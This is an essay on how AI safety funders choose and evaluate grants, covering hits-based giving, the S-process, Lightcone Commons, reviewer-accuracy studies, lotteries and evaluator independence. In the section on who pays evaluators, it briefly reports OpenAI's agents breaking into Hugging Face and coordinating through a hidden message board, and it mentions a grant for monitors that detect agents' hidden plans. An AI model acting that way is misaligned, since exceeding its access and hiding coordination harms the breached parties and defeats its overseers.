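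Analysts argued for years about how much of its economy the Soviet Union spent on its military. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, to between 11% and 13%. Marshall thought this was still too low, because the agency missed some military costs and overestimated the size of the economy. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the agency estimated spending of 12 in an economy of 100, the share would be 12%, but if the true figures were 15 and 60, it would be 25%. A country that spends a quarter of its output on its military will struggle to keep up a long competition. Knowing the Soviet share was therefore useful for nearly every American program, but it didn't show which one to fund.

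Marshall's staff also asked what American weapons led the Soviets to buy. McNamara's analysts had compared bombers and missiles as ways of destroying targets, and the B-70 did badly. But the Soviet Union had very long borders and feared a surprise attack from the air, so American bombers gave it a reason to keep buying radars and interceptors. Money spent on those could not go to missiles aimed at the United States. McNamara's analysts had left this benefit out of their comparison, though nobody could say how much Soviet spending a given bomber caused.

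The Pentagon kept most of the assessments secret, and few people read them, so outsiders could rarely compare them with later events. Marshall's admirers credit the office with recognizing Soviet economic weakness early. The political scientist Michael Desch has argued that it also exaggerated threats. Without a list of the office's judgments and how each turned out, it is hard to say who is right.

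An AI safety funder could write a similar diagnosis by comparing how fast AI capabilities and safety methods are improving and identifying where researchers have an advantage, such as being able to look inside a model. This might help the funder choose a research direction, but the funder would still have to choose among applicants.

### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described how it chooses what to fund. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise no effect. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally good. Karnofsky expected a few enormous successes, or "hits", to account for most of what philanthropy achieves, and was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

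Open Philanthropy first chooses a cause that is important, neglected and possible to make progress on. It then hires someone who knows the field and its people well, or has a generalist spend a lot of time learning it. For each project, the staff consider how much good it could do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it could do if it were misguided. A staff member recommends the grant in an internal document, and other staff write the public explanation only after decision-makers have approved the basic case. Karnofsky worried that staff would otherwise avoid good grants that were hard to explain.

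Karnofsky also rejected the usual requirements of strong evidence, expert agreement and a high chance of success for Open Philanthropy's grants, because they would have excluded some of philanthropy's greatest successes. One was Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He admits that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody knows how many similar bets failed.

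Tolerating failure makes sense if the hits are large enough. But a funder who expects most grants to fail, and expects outsiders to disagree with its choices, can explain away almost any bad result. Karnofsky answered that staff should understand the subject deeply and look for the best counterarguments. That may improve their choices, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to tell whether it has.

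### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, uses a more explicit procedure called the S-process. It doesn't require evaluators to agree.

To enter the round, an applicant usually needs a small grant from someone the fund has authorized to make one, although an evaluator can also bring in an application. The evaluators then declare conflicts of interest and investigate the applicants. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve that directly estimates the marginal return, which is the value of the next dollar after the applicant has received a given amount.

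Software then simulates how each evaluator would spend a budget. The evaluators take turns giving money to whichever applicant they value most at that point (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). The table shows an invented case in which two evaluators each have $200,000 and give it in steps of $100,000.

| Project | Evaluator A's value for each $100,000 | Evaluator B's value for each $100,000 | Grant if they average their values | Grant if they take turns |
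|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, then 7 | 7, then 5 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Y | 8, then 6 | 6, then 5 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Z | 0, then 0 | 9, then 8 | $0 | $200,000 |

Evaluator A gives its first $100,000 to X and its second to Y, while Evaluator B gives both of its $100,000 steps to Z. If they had averaged the values they assigned, Z would have received nothing.

The evaluators see these results and meet to discuss them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the evaluators choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They can change their curves until the end of the last meeting. Donors also draw curves, but for evaluators instead of projects. For example, a donor might value evaluator A's first $500,000 of recommendations most, and after that value A's and evaluator B's equally. The software uses these curves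 to calculate how much money each evaluator controls. In at least one round, donors could also adjust the final grants. That round distributed $21.29 million, including $9.62 million recommended by a sister program.

Letting one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project helps unusual ideas get funded, but it also helps bad ones. If each of eight evaluators independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one of them does is about 34%. A project that only one person likes may also have been funded because that person overrated it, an example of the optimizer's curse. For projects that could do serious harm, considering the worst plausible case, as in Open Philanthropy's procedure, is a useful check.

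Evaluators also have too little time. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, says the latest round had more than 200 applications, even after an initial filter. Evaluators are supposed to spend about 30 hours, or about 9 minutes per application if they read them all. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still found it impossible to keep track of so many projects. Mowshowitz says the process "was clearly breaking down" but remains positive about it overall.

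### Lightcone Commons and its first round

Oliver Habryka, who worked on the software for the S-process, launched a broader version in 2026. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), any approved donor can join a round, read the applications and most evaluations, and leave without giving anything. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves.

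When several donors like the same project, each would prefer to wait and let the others pay. To discourage this, Lightcone Commons divides the bill in proportion to the donors' budgets, up to the amount that each is willing to see the project receive. Suppose one donor has $3 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first donor pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, bringing each donor's total to $75,000.

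Applications for the first round closed on August 22, with recommendations due about two months later. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the largest donors, and two existing funds, the Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, planned to add about $2 million each. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the round's grants are decided, and aims to hold a new round every three months. It is too early to know what the grants will achieve.

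Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who guides $5 million earns $100,000, which could attract good people to a job that takes at least 40 hours to start and 20 to 30 hours a round after that. But the fee depends on persuading donors, not on whether the projects work. It would be better to hold back part of the fee and pay it later to evaluators whose predictions prove accurate, even if this means waiting a year or two.

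Donors and evaluators can argue in writing against someone else's grant, but they can't block it. The platform can decline to handle a payment, but the donor can still send the money directly.

### How well reviewers predict results

Government science agencies have much more experience with expert judgment than AI safety funders do, and economists have compared their reviewers' scores with the results of the funded research. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015) examines more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for applicants' earlier records, it found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer related patents. The reviewers therefore seem to have noticed something beyond reputation.

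Those averages are less useful to a funder who can support only the best few applications. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the roughly 103,000 grants from the same data that scored in the top 20%. Within this group, scores poorly predicted which grants would be the most productive.

Reviewers also disagree. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to score 25 real NIH applications in cancer research. Two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won grants, though, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers could recognize a hopeless application.

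Studies that include only funded applicants understate how well reviewers' scores predict results across all applicants. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later results among all applicants, both are normally distributed, and the funder supports the top 10%. Among funded applicants, the correlation would be only about 0.23 because their scores are so similar. Their results would still average 0.9 standard deviations above those of applicants chosen at random, so reviewers can be good at screening out weak proposals even if they rank the strong ones poorly.

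All of this evidence measures success by papers, citations or patents. AI safety funders care about outcomes further removed from the research and have far fewer past grants to learn from. Their judgment may be better than the NIH's, since they can talk to applicants for weeks, but nobody has comparable evidence that it is.

### Betting on people

A funder can choose a good researcher and give that person time, instead of judging a project. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave biologists renewable five-year appointments (now seven years), let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

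In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mostly on NIH funding. After adjusting for differences in the scientists' earlier records, they estimated that a Hughes appointment raised output by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

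The Hughes scientists had more hits and more failures, as Karnofsky's argument predicts. But they also had more money, and the institute may have noticed promise that their earlier publications didn't show. The study is good evidence that selection, money and freedom together made the difference, but weaker evidence that freedom alone did.

Funding people can also prolong the effects of early luck. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a study of young Dutch researchers whose review scores fell just above or just below the cutoff for a grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding as the losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that work done with the first grant explained the advantage. A safety funder that counts later grants as a sign of success,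 as Manifund did with Timaeus, may partly be measuring this effect.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank the strong applications, a funder could choose among them at random. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011) tested how much luck already affected grants from Australia's medical research council. They repeatedly resampled panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals to see what slightly different panels would have decided. About 9% of the proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and the other 29% won or lost depending on the panel.

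A funder that could support 20 of every 100 such proposals might fund the 9 clear winners, reject the 61 clear losers, and draw the remaining 11 from the middle group. Reviewers would not have to spend hours on differences they can't see. But applicants usually spend more time than reviewers do. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing proposals for a single round of the same council's grants. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a simpler case: if 300 people each spend a day applying for a fellowship that pays for one year of work, together they spend more working time than the fellowship funds.

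New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a partial lottery for some grants since 2013. Reviewers check that a proposal is sound and could be transformative, and the council picks winners at random from those that pass. In a 2020 survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 63% of respondents accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40% would accept it for others. Applicants generally said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their proposals, so the lottery alone did not reduce the largest burden, which is applicants' time. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when panels can't separate proposals near the funding cutoff. The British Academy began a trial of a partial lottery for small grants in 2022.

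These lottery programs have taught funders more about fairness and acceptance than about which method produces better research. But a lottery also lets funders test whether funding matters, because the winners and losers of the draw differ only by chance. Any later gap between the two groups is an estimate of the grant's counterfactual impact.

Suppose a safety funder picks 50 winners by lottery from 100 borderline proposals, and two years later 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers have produced a method that someone else uses. The estimated effect of the grants would be a 20 percentage point increase in the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 39 points. The funder would need several rounds to get a precise estimate, and would have to track losers who found money elsewhere. Even a rough estimate would be better evidence than most funders have now.

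### Indicators produced by AI

The UK's Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how to fund and organize research, is looking for another alternative to reviewers and citation counts. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) describes the unit's plan for a "basket of indicators" of qualities such as novelty, rigor and impact. AI would calculate the indicators, and researchers would test each one on a specific task before adding it to the basket.

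Ben Steyn, who co-leads the unit, prefers this to asking a chatbot whether a paper is good, because that leaves the chatbot to define "good". Steyn thinks people should keep making the value judgments about quality, and the unit is paying philosophers of science to consider who should decide how much weight each indicator gets. The unit has not committed to using the indicators in funding decisions.

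Separate indicators are better than one score for the reasons RAND's economists gave when they kept lives and dollars apart. But researchers wrote the existing papers without knowing about the indicators, and once grants depend on a novelty score, applicants can have AI tools rewrite a proposal until its score rises. The unit could test for this by inviting some researchers to raise their scores without changing the research. An indicator they can raise easily might still be useful for studying science as a whole, but a funder should not use it to choose grants.

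### Shared blind spots and personal ties

AI safety grantmakers often know the applicants and each other. In the hits-based giving essay, Karnofsky disclosed living with friends from the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Asking them not to give advice or apply for money would have excluded some of the people whose judgment Karnofsky valued most. Open Philanthropy instead told its decision-makers about these ties and sought views from staff who didn't share them.

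Grants involving personal ties could be large. When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. These facts help outsiders decide how closely to check the grant, though they don't show that it was a mistake. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about such relationships.

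Close ties help because someone who has worked with an applicant for years may know more about them than any reviewer could learn from a proposal. But a small group can share a mistaken assumption without noticing, and an applicant who rejects that assumption will look confused to everyone in the group.

New funding doesn't necessarily bring new judgment about what to support. Lightcone Commons draws on Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money and imports applications from existing funds. Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in part of 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but those donors relied on its advice.

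Discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them. If evaluators see one another's curves early, they may adjust their own toward those of the most confident evaluator. The S-process could record each evaluator's first curves before anyone else sees them. Comparing the first and final curves with later results would show whether discussion had improved anyone's judgment.

### Who pays the evaluators

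Personal ties matter even more when the grantee's job is to judge an AI company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) traces Redwood's funding to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended the arrangement, arguing that philanthropy can move faster than government and that the companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

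The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 evaluation organizations, has since proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and said these evaluators should be meaningfully independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members are not independent in this way. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy.

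Bak-Coleman uses a standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". To show why an outsider might, Bak-Coleman imagines a charity built on oil money that pays a group to evaluate BP and Shell.

METR said in 2025 that it did not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free access to models and computing credits. Bak-Coleman expects others to respond that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. These steps remove much of the personal profit. But if a charity holds the shares, its budget still rises and falls with the companies' value, and so may the budgets of the evaluators it supports.

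Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but doesn't show that they biased any result. According to the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, a finding that reflected badly on the company. One critical report can't establish whether such connections bias evaluators, especially since nobody knows which reports evaluators chose not to write. The criticism is most convincing when applied to public trust, because that trust depends on what people can check.

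Some company money reaches researchers more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs an AI Safety Fund that also receives money from philanthropies. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. One grant went to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to build monitors that detect AI agents' hidden plans.

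The forum's proposal resembles the US system of resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Plant owners fund most of the regulator's budget through fees, but the government sets the fees and assigns the inspectors, so an owner can't replace one who finds problems. AI companies could likewise pay into a fund that a public body controls. Until such a fund exists, evaluators could publish their donors' holdings in AI companies, and philanthropies could guarantee several years of funding regardless of what the evaluators find.

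### A crash in AI shares

New AI fortunes would make safety funding more dependent on share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how much safety funding would disappear if they did. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already heavily exposed to AI. One commenter, who reported that Claude had put the chance of a crash at 10%, thought it might be higher.

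Suppose a donor has 80% of their wealth in AI shares and spends a fixed fraction of their total wealth each year, currently $100 million. If the shares fell by 80%, the budget would drop to $36 million. If the donor had first sold half the shares and moved the money into safe assets, the budget would drop to $68 million. By selling, the donor would also give up half of any further gains in the shares.

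Another commenter suggested that this might be acceptable because safety money would be worth much less if AI slowed down. But TNW argues that budgets for checking AI would shrink just when the case for checking it became stronger. Which view is right depends on the cause of the crash. If models stop improving, there may be more time to do the research. If prices fall because of a serious accident, or because cheaper competitors take the profits, the danger could be just as great or greater. A funder can set aside enough cash to honor its existing grants without predicting the cause.

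### Written predictions and past grants

Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, says that funders like it have a strong record of starting valuable groups and careers that would not otherwise have existed. This may be true, but it is hard to check when funders choose which successes to describe and make their own estimates of what would have happened without their support.

Counting successes takes too long to show which grantmaker is better. Suppose one grantmaker's projects succeed 10% of the time and another's succeed 5% of the time. After 50 grants each, there is still a 22% chance that the worse grantmaker has at least as many successes as the better one. By then, several years may have passed, and the staff may have changed.

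Grantmakers can learn faster if they write down predictions about a project's intermediate steps. Before approving a grant, a grantmaker might put a 70% chance on the team hiring three researchers within a year and a 40% chance on an outside laboratory reproducing its main result within two. The Brier score can then measure how far the predictions were from the outcomes. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

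*How accurate are our predictions?* (2022), by Open Philanthropy researcher Javier Prieto, reviewed several hundred predictions that the organization's staff had made about grants. The predictions were fairly well calibrated, with an average Brier score of about 0.22. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every prediction, though the score also depends on how hard the questions were. The review shows that grantmakers can keep a record of their errors, but not that the grants reduced risk, since a person can predict a project's milestones accurately without knowing whether the project is worth doing. Someone other than the grantmaker should decide which predictions came true, for the same reason that district advisers in Vietnam should not have graded their own progress.

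A review of past grants can find problems that nobody thought to predict. In 2021 Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019, many of them related to AI safety. Six had gone better than expected, five about as expected, three worse than hoped, and three had not succeeded. Sempere found too little information to judge the other six. If the first two groups count as successes, the success rate was between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six turned out. The ratings also depended on one person's view of what to expect. The review is still more informative than a list of favorite grants because it includes failures and grants whose outcomes are unknown.

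Funders could publish such a review every few years, covering all the grants from a given year or a random sample of them. They should also include some rejected applicants, because if the rejected projects did equally well with money from other sources, the funder's selection added little.

### Several funders and staged grants

Project Hindsight included cases of disputed ideas that succeeded, which is a good reason to have several funders, provided they don't all rely on the same advisers. One could fund mainly theory, another could favor unknown applicants, and a government program could use reviewers from outside the AI safety community. They could share facts, such as whether an applicant had misused money, but keep their assessments private until each had decided. That would take more staff time and might annoy applicants, so it makes most sense for large or unusual proposals.

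Resolution says Coefficient Giving will be its only supporter at first, and that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the two first spoke. Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

These conditions limit waste, because Coefficient can keep up to a third of the money for something else if Resolution can't find enough good researchers. The unconditional part also lets Resolution offer stable jobs, which would be difficult if the whole grant could end after a year. But the announced conditions depend on how much money Resolution can use, not what it discovers, so a team that hired quickly and pursued a hopeless approach could still qualify for the rest.

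The Laude Institute's Moonshots program ties its second-stage funding more closely to the work. Bak-Coleman's *Oh Laude-y!* describes how a committee chooses eight teams for grants of $250,000 each. After six months of development and a "Demo Day", the teams compete for a $10 million round. The first stage costs $2 million in total, a modest price for information about eight ideas. Bak-Coleman objects that the program treats science like a startup accelerator and that its topics favor industry. The deadline also gives teams a reason to work on whatever will look best on Demo Day, since six months is enough to build an impressive demonstration but often too short to learn whether a theory is right.

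Trattner and LaRosa suggest a better test for early-stage work, which is to give small preparation grants for questions that aren't ready for a full application and judge each grant by the uncertainty it resolves. A safety researcher might get $200,000 to find out whether a method that works on small models also works on one 100 times larger. A clear "no" would count as a success for that grant, even though the funder wouldn't then pay for the next stage. This only works if researchers can report a "no" without losing the chance of a grant for a different idea.
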